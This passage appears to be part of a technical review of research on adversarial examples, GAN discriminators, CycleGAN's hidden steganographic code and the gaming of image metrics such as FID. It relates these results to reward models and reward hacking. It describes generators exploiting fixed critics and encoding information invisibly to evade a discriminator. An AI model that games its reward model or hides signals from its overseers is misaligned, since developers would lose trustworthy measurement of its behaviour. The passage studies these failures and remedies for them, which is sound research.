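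Later tests were less favourable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built their own robust version of CIFAR-10 and attacked the resulting classifier with a stronger method. Its accuracy fell to 12.37% when the attack could change each value by up to four brightness steps. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment and measured 42.2% accuracy for changes of up to three steps and 2.0% for up to eight. Their adversarially trained classifier reached 61.6% at eight steps.

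Crawford and colleagues also found a likely reason. They used the classifier trained on robust pictures as a filter too, and the pictures it produced looked much like those from an ordinary classifier. The classifier trained on robust pictures had apparently gone back to fragile patterns, although its training pictures were supposed to lack them. If the same holds for reward models, cleaning the preference data would not make them robust unless developers also changed the training method.

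### Images relabelled to match an invisible change

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the visible content of each picture but gave it a wrong label. For example, they took a picture of a cat and chose "deer" as its new label. They used an ordinary classifier's gradients to adjust the pixels in 100 steps until that classifier classified the picture as a deer, keeping the total change to at most 0.5. Then they labelled the picture "deer". A person looking through this training set would see clear pictures with wrong labels.

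They made two versions. In the random-label set, each picture got a random class. In the shifted-label set, each class moved to the next one on the list, so every cat was labeled a deer and every deer a dog. The researchers trained new classifiers on these sets and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine broad groups, such as dogs and birds.

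| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted-label result is more surprising because visible content also predicts the labels in that training set. Every picture that looks like a cat, for example, has the label "deer". A classifier that learned these pairings would call every cat in the test set a deer and get every other picture wrong too. The trained classifier gave the correct label for 43.7% of test pictures and the shifted label for 16.2%, so it had relied more on the invisible changes than on the visible content.

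Memorizing chance details of the training pictures (overfitting) can't explain this either, because the patterns worked on pictures the classifier had never seen. The classifier also reached 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later.

The outcome reversed when the researchers used a robust classifier to make the small changes. A new classifier trained on that shifted-label set gave only 5.8% of test pictures the correct label and 65.5% the shifted label. The changes no longer carried a strong hidden signal, so the new classifier learned from what was visible.

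The random-label result should be interpreted more cautiously. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the small changes might also contain faint traces of visible features, and tested this by training a linear model on only ten provably robust features. The model reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label set, well above chance, but only 6.81% after training on the shifted-label set. Visible features therefore account for some of the 63.3% accuracy from random labels, but probably not for the 43.7% from shifted labels. Crawford and colleagues' replication gave accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, respectively.

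### Whether the labels carried the information

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the invisible changes weren't necessary. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, until it got 63.1% of test pictures right. Wallace then had it label all 50,000 training pictures and threw away the ones it labelled correctly. A new network trained only on the remaining 18,768 pictures, all unaltered and mislabelled, got 49.7% right on the normal test set.

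This happens because a trained network's mistakes aren't random. It may call a horse a frog because the background is green, and a new network that sees many such mistakes learns to associate green with frogs, which is often right. In another variant, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label photographs of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained on these photographs and labels then recognized 91.04% of real digits.

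Ilyas and colleagues accepted the results but thought they supported the original claim. A new network can pick up useful features from another network's mistakes only if those mistakes depend on useful features. Wallace's experiments also suggest that a critic trained on AI-generated preferences could learn the hidden habits of the model that labelled its data, even if developers removed the correct labels or changed the subject matter.

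### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built the adversarial examples, mentioned in the theory section, that fail to transfer to other classifiers. The method attacks one classifier, $f$, while keeping ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, on the right answer. The ten have the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The search looks for a small change to the picture $x$ that minimizes

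$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $L$ measures a classifier's error, $y_{\text{target}}$ is the wrong class and $y$ the right one. If a pattern is useful for recognizing the wrong class, the other ten classifiers will probably respond to it too, so the search avoids it.

These examples, with changes of up to eight brightness steps, fooled the attacked classifier 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Standard adversarial examples fooled the newly trained classifier 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of example. A network trained on the new kind gave the shifted label for 75.9% of ordinary test pictures and the correct label for only 2.5%, so it had learned from the visible content.

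Nakkiran's figures for standard adversarial examples also qualify the original result. The network trained on these examples gave the correct label for 23.7% of test pictures and the shifted label for 40.4%. It had learned something from the invisible patterns, but it relied more on the visible ones, unlike the network in the original study. Whether a network relies more on hidden patterns therefore depends on details such as the kind and size of the changes made to the pictures.

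Another of Nakkiran's experiments shows that a network can become vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile patterns. The task was to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand very large changes to the pictures. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 1% of the brightness range then reversed the network's answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Human preference data are also noisy, so a reward model that fits every recorded choice might develop similar weaknesses.

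In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features, or to the data alone.

### How often each weakness occurs

Crawford and colleagues measured how many adversarial examples rely on shared patterns and how many on the quirks of one network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged the predictions of the four. Then they compared the averaged predictions for the original picture $x$ and the altered picture $x'$:

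$$\mathrm{JS}_\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{JS}\left(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\right)}{d}$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the averaged prediction, JS (the Jensen–Shannon distance) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $d$ is the typical distance between ordinary pictures from the two classes. A value near 0 means that the change barely affected the other networks' predictions, so the attack used a quirk. A value of 1 means that their predictions for the altered picture and the original differ as much as their predictions for a real deer and a real cat typically do.

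For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the share of successful adversarial examples with a value below 0.1 fell from 64.3% for changes of up to one brightness step to 39.6% for three, 14.5% for five and 0.2% for eight. Tiny changes are enough to exploit a network's quirks, but when larger changes are allowed, a gradient search mostly finds the patterns that networks share.

This is relevant to which weakness an image generator would exploit if it were trained against a critic. A generator that follows a critic's gradients isn't limited to one brightness step, so it may well end up using shared patterns, which a second critic of the same kind would miss. However, the study only attacked individual pictures and didn't train a generator. Its measure also depends on networks with different starting weights learning nearly the same thing. Crawford and colleagues say this may not hold for some designs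 and datasets.

The two weaknesses respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps a network's error low even when its weights shift slightly, cut the share of quirk-based examples at one brightness step from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to manipulate the shared patterns was 0.38, the same as with ordinary training, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

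Small random edits to the picture also separate the two kinds of example. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured adversarial examples. Standard examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those built by Nakkiran's method went back to the right label. Developers could therefore catch many quirk-based exploits by scoring a cropped copy of each picture, but they would miss most exploits that use shared patterns.

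### Knowledge or artifacts

A pattern that many networks share could still be a by-product of how they all learn. Li and colleagues tested this by training networks without labels on CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt with an ordinary or a robust filter. They used contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match different versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in missing patches; and a diffusion model, which removes noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned.

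To compare the methods fairly, Li and colleagues divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy on the original pictures. The lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary supervised learning was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between learning methods, even when the design was the same. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and don't contain much real information about the picture.

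The low ratio may partly reflect how the pictures were built. A picture rebuilt with an ordinary filter still looks mostly like its random starting picture, and training without labels does little to make a model use the faint pattern on top. Most critics do learn from labels, such as raters' choices, so a shortcut that works only in supervised learning can still affect them. The transfer result suggests that a second critic will catch more exploits if it learned differently from the first, and that a different network design alone will not help much.

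Buckner had proposed this kind of comparison in 2020, under the name of triangulation. If a pattern turns up under many different methods, it is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them. Buckner gives a personal example of a predictive artifact. On a cycling route in Germany, flickering sunlight in one forest reliably brought on a visual migraine, which happened nowhere else during Buckner's stay. The jagged shapes of the migraine were therefore a perfect predictor of being in that forest, even though they were not part of the forest itself.

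But a pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artifact. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks drab to people. Buckner also pointed out that what counts as an artifact depends on the purpose. A lens flare is a defect in most photographs, but the director of a *Star Trek* film added flares deliberately.

Buckner's other test is to intervene by changing the pattern and seeing whether anything else changes. Treating the migraine would not change the forest. For a critic, the equivalent is to add the pattern to a picture and check whether the picture gets better in a way that people care about. For example, in the relabelling experiments, adding the pattern that predicts "deer" to a picture of a cat did not turn it into a picture of a deer.

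### A classifier as the critic

A classifier serves as a critic when someone changes a picture to raise the classifier's score for a class. With an ordinary classifier, the result is usually useless. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes the changes as imperceptible and meaningless, whereas the same process with a robust classifier adds features that people associate with the class.

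Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used this difference to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They sampled a random starting image from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to photographs of the chosen class, then followed the robust classifier's gradient to raise that class's score, within a limit on the total change. The results resembled members of the class. The same approach turned apples into oranges and hand-drawn sketches into realistic animals, although the classifier had learned only to sort images. The paper presents randomly chosen samples and automatic scores as evidence, but no ratings from viewers.

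Adversarial training produces this effect because it penalizes a classifier when a small change to an image moves its output. The classifier stops depending on faint patterns, so raising its score a lot requires a large change to something it still uses, such as stripes or colour. In the theory section's example of a coarse visible property and a faint texture, following the ordinary classifier's gradient changes the texture 40 times as fast as the visible property. That gradient is 83 degrees away from the line joining the two class averages, and robust training reduces the angle to 40 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues proved more generally, for their Gaussian model, that the robust gradient lines up better with the real difference between the classes in the worst case over possible class averages.

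Changes that people can recognize can still exploit a critic. When Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, one type of robust classifier relied on the background, and changing images to raise its zebra score did not meaningfully translate horses into zebras. People can see a mistake like that, so robust training may turn some hidden exploits into ones that a spot-check would catch.

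The generated pictures also scored misleadingly well on another learned metric, the Inception Score, which uses a trained classifier to rate generated pictures and is higher when the classifier's predictions are confident. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Santurkar and colleagues' pictures scored 259.0, while those from BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, scored 233.1 at a slightly higher resolution. Their pictures did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones and is better when lower, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explained that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other networks and make them overconfident. On CIFAR-10, their pictures had an Inception Score of 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.22.

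### The price and limits of robust training

The loss of accuracy in the Gaussian model also appears in real classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.25% to 90.83%, and Crawford and colleagues found a drop from 94.1% to 87.8%. In both cases the error rate roughly doubled. The robust ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used to make their pictures was right only 45% of the time. For a critic that only ranks outputs, the loss of accuracy may outweigh the gain in robustness. But a generator that trains against a critic for a long time could still produce better pictures with the robust critic, even though it is less accurate.

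*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined 21 ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand changes of up to four brightness steps per value. It concluded that such classifiers can still differ markedly from people in how they categorize images, and that a good result on a robustness benchmark is no substitute for comparing a model's judgments with people's directly. The study used finished models that differed in training method, data and earlier training, with only one copy of each. Its results therefore don't show what causes the differences between the models, or whether making a vision model larger would bring its judgments closer to people's.

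## Image generators trained against a discriminator

In most of the classifier experiments, researchers deliberately added invisible patterns to pictures. Researchers can use generative adversarial networks (GANs) to test whether ordinary training produces such patterns, because a GAN's generator learns from a critic's gradients throughout its training.

### A critic that keeps learning

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into pictures, and a discriminator $D$ gives each picture $x$ a probability $D(x)$ of being real. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the following quantity and $G$ to lower it:

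$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The updates alternate. The discriminator first learns from a fresh batch of real and generated pictures, and the generator then takes one step along the discriminator's gradient. For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

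where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ are the probabilities of $x$ among real and generated pictures.

This formula explains why a discriminator is harder to exploit than a fixed critic. Suppose the discriminator by accident gives higher scores to pictures with a faint grid. The generator learns to add the grid until 60% of its pictures have it, compared with 1% of real photographs. If the grid were the only clue, the best discriminator would now give a picture with the grid a 1.6% chance of being real (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.60)). The grid now lowers the score, so the next generator updates remove it, whereas a fixed critic would have kept rewarding it.

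If the generated pictures match the real ones in every respect, the best discriminator gives every picture a one-half probability of being real, and the generator has nothing left to exploit. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum before each small generator update. Real training doesn't meet these conditions. The researchers also warned against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator, which is then in effect a fixed critic, because the generator may collapse and produce the same few pictures from many different random inputs.

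A hidden pattern can therefore last in a GAN if the discriminator fails to detect it, and is especially likely to if another part of the training also rewards it, as happened in CycleGAN.

### How CycleGAN hid photographs inside maps

CycleGAN is a 2017 system that learns to translate between two kinds of picture without matched examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017). One network, $F$, turns photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators, one for maps and one for photographs, score how real the results look.

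The discriminators alone would let $F$ draw a convincing map of somewhere else. CycleGAN therefore adds a reconstruction loss, which penalizes any difference between a picture and the result of translating it there and back:

$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

Here $x$ is a photograph and $y$ is a map. $F$ was meant to keep the streets and buildings in place because $G$ would need them to rebuild the photograph.

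The rebuilt photographs included details that were not visible in the generated maps. In one photograph that the system had not seen in training, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the rebuilt photograph had the dots in the right places. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph the researchers tried, and with other datasets.

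When they amplified the local contrast in a generated map, areas that had looked uniform turned out to contain a fine pattern, which a real map lacked. To test whether this pattern carried the missing details, they added noise $z$ to the maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed, averaging over 50 photographs:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\|G(F(x) + z) - G(F(x))\|_1$$

The change was close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or about three brightness steps. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, so $G$ got most of its information from fine detail rather than the map's visible shapes. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

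The hidden code was roughly additive, like the weighted sum in the theory section. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a grass field in two places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, $G$ produced a photograph with both trees. The changes were more than faint drawings of a tree, because each extended far beyond the tree's position and did not reliably produce a tree when added to an entirely different map.

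This code arose without anyone designing it. A map leaves out details such as roof colours and individual trees, so many photographs correspond to the same map, but the reconstruction loss still penalized the networks for every detail they failed to restore. Drawing the details visibly would have made the map look fake to the discriminator, so the networks encoded them in a faint pattern. A colour map of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and at one extra bit per value it could hold about 24 kilobytes, enough for a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

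The receiving network adapted too, because the reconstruction loss trained $F$ to write the pattern and $G$ to read it. Chu and colleagues showed this by searching for small changes to an arbitrary map that would make $G$ produce a photograph of their choice. They found changes that worked for virtually any starting map and were too faint to see. The changes needed became smaller as CycleGAN's training went on, and the researchers described $G$ as cooperating in an attack on itself.

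CycleGAN shows that gradient training can find an invisible channel without anyone intending it. A policy would probably find one less easily in an ordinary critic, because developers don't normally train a reward model to become more sensitive to a policy's faint signals.

### Making the hidden signal useless

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, found hidden signals in all three translation methods they examined. In one example, CycleGAN translated a video-game scene into a colour-coded map of objects and gave a car the colours for "building" and "tree", but it still rebuilt the car perfectly from that map.

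A hidden signal also appeared in translations between two animated actors performing the same actions. Each picture in this dataset has exactly one counterpart, so the translation doesn't have to lose any information. A mismatch in detail between the two sets of images makes hiding information more useful, but generators can hide it without one.

"Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs" suggests that the discriminator misses the faint code hidden in a translated picture because it never sees a real and a generated picture of the same content. The paper proposes adding a second discriminator that receives an original picture and its reconstruction in random order and has to pick the fake. It also proposes adding noise to each translated picture before reconstruction, so that a faint code would not survive.

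Bashkirova and colleagues measured how much information the generator hid by replacing every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use and recording how much the reconstruction error rose. For aerial photographs, the error rose by 21.8 with ordinary CycleGAN, 12.3 with added noise and 7.5 with the extra discriminator. Map accuracy also improved slightly, from 23.3% to 24.2% with noise and 24.1% with the extra discriminator. On the video-game scenes, noise reduced the rise in error from 27.4 to 9.2, but they also reduced the weight of the reconstruction loss in that run, which may explain part of the improvement.

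### How enlarging a picture leaves a pattern

GANs also leave faint traces that their training doesn't seem to reward. Researchers usually describe these traces by frequency. Gradual changes across a picture, such as the shading of a sky, are low frequencies, and changes from one pixel to the next are high frequencies.

A generator starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges it several times, which engineers call upsampling. One method inserts zeros between the existing values and leaves it to learned filters to smooth the result. A row of uniform grey, 5, 5, 5, 5, becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, which is the finest stripe a row of pixels can hold. In general, if $\hat a_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in a row of $N$ values, the enlarged row has

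$$\hat a^{\text{up}}_k = \hat a_{\,k \bmod N}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, 2N-1$$

so every coarse pattern gets an equally strong fine copy. Another method, interpolation, fills each gap with the average of its neighbours. Uniform grey stays uniform, but a stripe of 0, 10, 0, 10 turns into the broader 0, 5, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10, 5, and the picture ends up with too little fine detail.

Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, tested whether learned filters could correct the frequency errors introduced when a network enlarges an image. In a small network that doubled the size of images, up to three layers of 3-by-3 filters could not correct them, even with a penalty for wrong frequencies. Three layers of 5-by-5 filters removed most of the errors. A simple classifier that used only the strength of each frequency told real faces from generated ones with up to 100% accuracy.

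### What the discriminator penalizes

If a simple classifier can find these traces, a discriminator should learn to penalize them. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (Schwarz, Liao and Geiger, 2021) tests the generator and the discriminator separately to find out why the traces persist.

Generators were first trained to copy ten pictures, using pixel-by-pixel error instead of a discriminator. Some of the pictures were artificial, with equally strong coarse and fine patterns. Generators that upsampled by interpolation learned the coarse patterns first, and one type of these never learned the fine ones well. Generators that upsampled by inserting zeros learned both at about the same speed but left a checkerboard pattern in the images. The choice of upsampling method therefore biases the result.

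Zero insertion cannot fully explain the checkerboard, because the generator that used it learned to remove the pattern when training included a penalty for errors in the logarithm of each frequency's strength. Ordinary pixel error does little to discourage the checkerboard because it squares errors, so mistakes in weak patterns add little to the total. A 10% error in a pattern of strength 100 adds 100, while leaving out a pattern of strength 1 adds only 1.

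"On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models" tested the discriminator alone by replacing the generator with ten pictures and changing their pixels directly along the discriminator's gradient. Coarse and fine patterns of equal strength improved at about the same pace, so discriminators have no inherent trouble detecting fine detail. But the discriminators gave poor guidance on weak patterns, and most fine detail in natural photographs is weak. Discriminators also shrink pictures internally, and all the common ways of doing this put artifacts into the training signal.

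Schwarz and colleagues then gave StyleGAN2, a leading generator at the time, an extra discriminator that received only the strength of each frequency. The table shows how often a simple classifier could still use frequencies to tell real pictures from generated ones (50% is chance), along with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID; lower is better).

| Pictures | Classifier accuracy, before → after | FID, before → after |
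|---|---|---|
| Cats | 92% → 80% | 6.5 → 8.4 |
| Dogs | 92% → 66% | 7.4 → 12.1 |
| Faces | 99% → 94% | 2.8 → 3.1 |

The traces became weaker but did not disappear, and FID got worse in every case.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* that discriminators can rely too heavily on fine detail. They combined the low frequencies of one CIFAR-10 picture with the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, of another. The discriminator scored real pictures lower with fine detail from a generated picture than with fine detail from another real one, wherever the researchers set the boundary between low and high frequencies. In some examples, the discriminator's output for the fine detail alone matched its output for the whole picture, while its output for a blurred copy differed, even though a person would find that copy similar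 to the original.

The researchers concluded that discriminators use high frequencies as a shortcut, which draws the generator's training away from a picture's visible content. When they filtered high frequencies out of all of the discriminator's inputs, FID on celebrity faces fell from 12.46 to 7.17 for one GAN and from 21.52 to 6.59 for another. On CIFAR-10, the first GAN improved much less, from 20.05 to 18.54.

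Both studies could be right even though they seem to disagree, because a discriminator can react strongly to fine detail and still give the generator poor guidance on correcting it. Both rely mainly on automatic measures of picture quality, so the FID changes don't show that viewers would prefer one set of pictures to another.

### Visible droplets in StyleGAN

An artifact can also persist when people can see it. Most pictures from the original StyleGAN had blobs that looked like water droplets. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) called this puzzling in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, because the discriminator should have been able to detect such a consistent flaw. They found a droplet in the generator's internal layers even when none was obvious in the finished picture.

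"Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN" traced the blob-shaped artifacts in StyleGAN's images to a step that rescales each internal layer of numbers, called a feature map, to a standard average and spread. This erases information about how strong one feature map is compared with another. The generator can get around this by creating a large spike in one spot. Suppose a map has 10,000 values with a spread of about 1. If one value rises to 1,000, the spread increases to about 10, and the rescaling shrinks all the other values to about a tenth of their former size. The generator can therefore control the strength of the rest of the map by varying the size of the spike.

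The droplets disappeared when Karras and colleagues removed the rescaling step, and also when they replaced it with one based on expected rather than actual values. The droplet was missing from perhaps 0.1% of the original StyleGAN's pictures, and those pictures were severely corrupted, so the generator had come to depend on it. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) also attributes the droplets to the generator's architecture, and found that it promotes runaway growth of some internal values.

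Removing the droplets barely changed the automatic FID score on faces, which fell from 4.40 to 4.39. Many observers had noticed the droplets, so people could see a fault that the score hardly reflected.

### Exploitation or an unpenalized fault

A pattern may persist in generated images because it improves the training score, or because the critic penalizes the mistake too weakly to remove it. One way to find out is to remove the pattern and measure the score again. If the score gets worse, the pattern was improving it.

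By this test, CycleGAN's hidden code was exploitation, because adding noise or JPEG compression to the image ruined the reconstruction. The code lowered the reconstruction loss, which depends on the network that receives the image. The discriminators contributed only by failing to penalize the code.

The frequency artifacts look more like faults than exploits of the discriminator. Li, Xia and colleagues found that generated pictures scored higher with fine detail from a real picture than with fine detail from another generated one, so the artifacts lowered the generator's score. Some artifacts also remained when the filter removed fine detail from the discriminator's input during training, so they can arise without being rewarded. However, these tests used finished discriminators. During training, a generator may briefly exploit a weakness before the next discriminator updates fix it.

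The droplets are harder to classify because the discriminator presumably didn't reward them directly, but the generator needed them to produce pictures that scored well.

More training against the same critic tends to strengthen a pattern that raises the critic's score, whereas a fault that doesn't raise the score gets no such reinforcement. Because a detector may recognize generated pictures by either one, its success is not evidence that their generator exploited a critic.

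### Traces in current generators

These GAN studies date from 2017 to 2021. Most leading image generators now use diffusion, which turns noise into a picture step by step. Many work on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate network called a decoder expands to full size.

*Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025) found that pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney still have regular peaks in their frequencies, which researchers generally attribute to upsampling in the decoder. A simple detector that measured only these peaks caught 98.5% of DALL·E 3's pictures and all of Midjourney's, but only 30% of those from another generator, Starry AI. The pictures were uncompressed, and Mandelli and colleagues expected JPEG compression to fool this detector easily.

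Other traces exist. When Mandelli and colleagues erased the peaks, only one of five neural-network detectors lost about half of its detections, while the other four lost between 0% and 26%, averaged across generators.

Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, looked for the remaining traces by adding some noise to real photographs and having a diffusion model remove it. The results looked almost identical to the originals, but detectors increasingly classified them as generated as the amount of noise rose. They swapped frequencies between the original and processed photographs and found that the detectors relied mainly on low and middle frequencies, which survive resizing and JPEG compression much better than fine detail does.

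A detector trained on generated pictures only from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, also separated real pictures almost perfectly from those made by two generators released in November 2025 and January 2026. One of these generators has no decoder of the usual kind, so decoder upsampling can't be the only source of the traces the detector picks up. Cozzolino and colleagues say that how diffusion produces these traces is still an open problem.

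When a tool replaces part of a photograph, most of the trace it leaves comes from passing the picture through an encoder and decoder. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, attributed 97% of the frequency change in the untouched background to this step. One detector classified 1% of real photographs as fake before this step and 91% after this step alone. Commercial detectors were right more than 90% of the time on pictures edited in the ordinary way, whereas people recognized 63.8% of those edits.

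Developers still usually train the decoders in current systems partly against a discriminator. The traces survive that training, as they did in GANs. *Spectral and Trajectory Regularization for Diffusion Transformer Super-Resolution* (2026) describes a recent example, a diffusion model trained with help from a discriminator to sharpen pictures in one step. The discriminator reduced the artifacts, but a repeating pattern remained, so the researchers added a separate frequency penalty to suppress it.

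### Discriminators as a remedy for reward hacking

Since 2025, several groups have used discriminators to make fixed reward models harder to exploit. *AdvDMD* (2026) found that training a fast image generator against a fixed reward model caused noticeable blurring and colour shifts, while a discriminator gave a more stable reward. *CoRe* (2026) compared fixed and continually updated reward models for video. The gap between the scores of generated and real videos grew during training with the fixed model, but stayed near zero with the updated one, which took 5 to 10 training steps for every step of the generator.

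A small gap is to be expected from a critic that keeps adapting, and it doesn't show that the videos look real. *CoRe* warns that generated videos can match the reward of good real ones without matching their quality, especially if the reward model discriminates poorly. It therefore adds a second training term that pulls the generated videos' internal features towards those of preferred real videos.

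A discriminator also doesn't cancel the biases of a reward model used alongside it. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trained image generators with an adversarial reward and matched an existing method's benchmark scores. However, optimizing for PickScore, a model of human preferences, still tended to reduce image quality.

The timing of discriminator updates also matters. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds the reward $-\log(1 - D(y))$ to the main reward for a chord sequence $y$. After an initial phase, it updates the discriminator only when the recent average of this term exceeds 1, which corresponds to the discriminator rating a sequence about 63% likely to be real. Otherwise the discriminator stays frozen, so the policy is again training against a fixed critic.

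## Image and video scores that rise without better pictures

Unlike discriminators, most of the scoring methods that developers use to compare or train image generators stay fixed. Experiments on quality metrics and models of human preference show how far scores can rise while the pictures stay the same or get worse.

### What FID compares

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures, usually 50,000 real and 50,000 generated. Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, which come from the layer just before its class scores. FID then compares the averages $\mu$ and the covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of these numbers in the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

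$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

With only one number per picture, the formula becomes $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If that number has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in real photographs, and a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in generated ones, FID is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. FID is zero when the means and covariances match, even if the two sets differ in other ways.

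A lower FID therefore means better pictures only if the 2,048 numbers capture what people see. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that they do. Inception-V3 learned to sort pictures into ImageNet's classes, so it can ignore anything that doesn't help with that task. It also computes its class scores from the 2,048 numbers in one simple step.

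To find out which parts of a picture affect FID most, the researchers computed the statistics for 49,999 generated pictures, added one more, and used gradients to measure how strongly FID responded to each region of the new picture. They tried this on faces from StyleGAN2 trained on the FFHQ portrait collection. FID usually depended most on regions outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception-V3 assigns portraits to classes such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard", and the sensitive regions matched where those objects would be. For pictures of cats, which ImageNet does cover, FID depended much more on the animal.

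### A lower FID from the same generator

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then lowered FID without changing the generator or editing its images. They counted how many real portraits Inception-V3 put in each class, then drew generated portraits until each class matched its real count, discarding any that fell into a class that was already full. FID dropped from 5.30 to 4.70, or 11.3%.

In a stronger version, they generated 250,000 portraits and adjusted a weight for each one by gradient descent to minimize FID. Drawing 50,000 of these portraits, with the weights as probabilities, brought FID down to 1.78.

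To check whether the sets had really improved, they recomputed the distance with features from other networks. One of these, CLIP, was trained to match pictures with captions and never trained on ImageNet.

| Source of the features | Change after matching classes | Change after optimizing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 (standard FID) | −11.3% | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier | −8.5% | −37.0% |
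| SwAV, trained without class labels | −0.7% | −12.7% |
| CLIP | −0.7% | −4.3% |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues noted that a 60% improvement in FID would normally count as a major breakthrough and be obvious to the eye. But the portraits with the largest weights had about the same mix of realistic faces and visible artifacts as those with the smallest. The distance based on CLIP fell by about 40% in another comparison, where the pictures did look better, so it is probably not just less sensitive than FID.

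The researchers define a metric's *perceptual null space* as the changes that move its score without changing the result in a way people perceive. In this case the exploit changes only the mix of portraits. Each portrait is an ordinary output of the generator, so someone who inspected them one by one would find nothing unusual. As in the classifier experiments, a second critic with similar training, here ResNet-50, shared much of the first critic's weakness.

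### When training finds the same weakness

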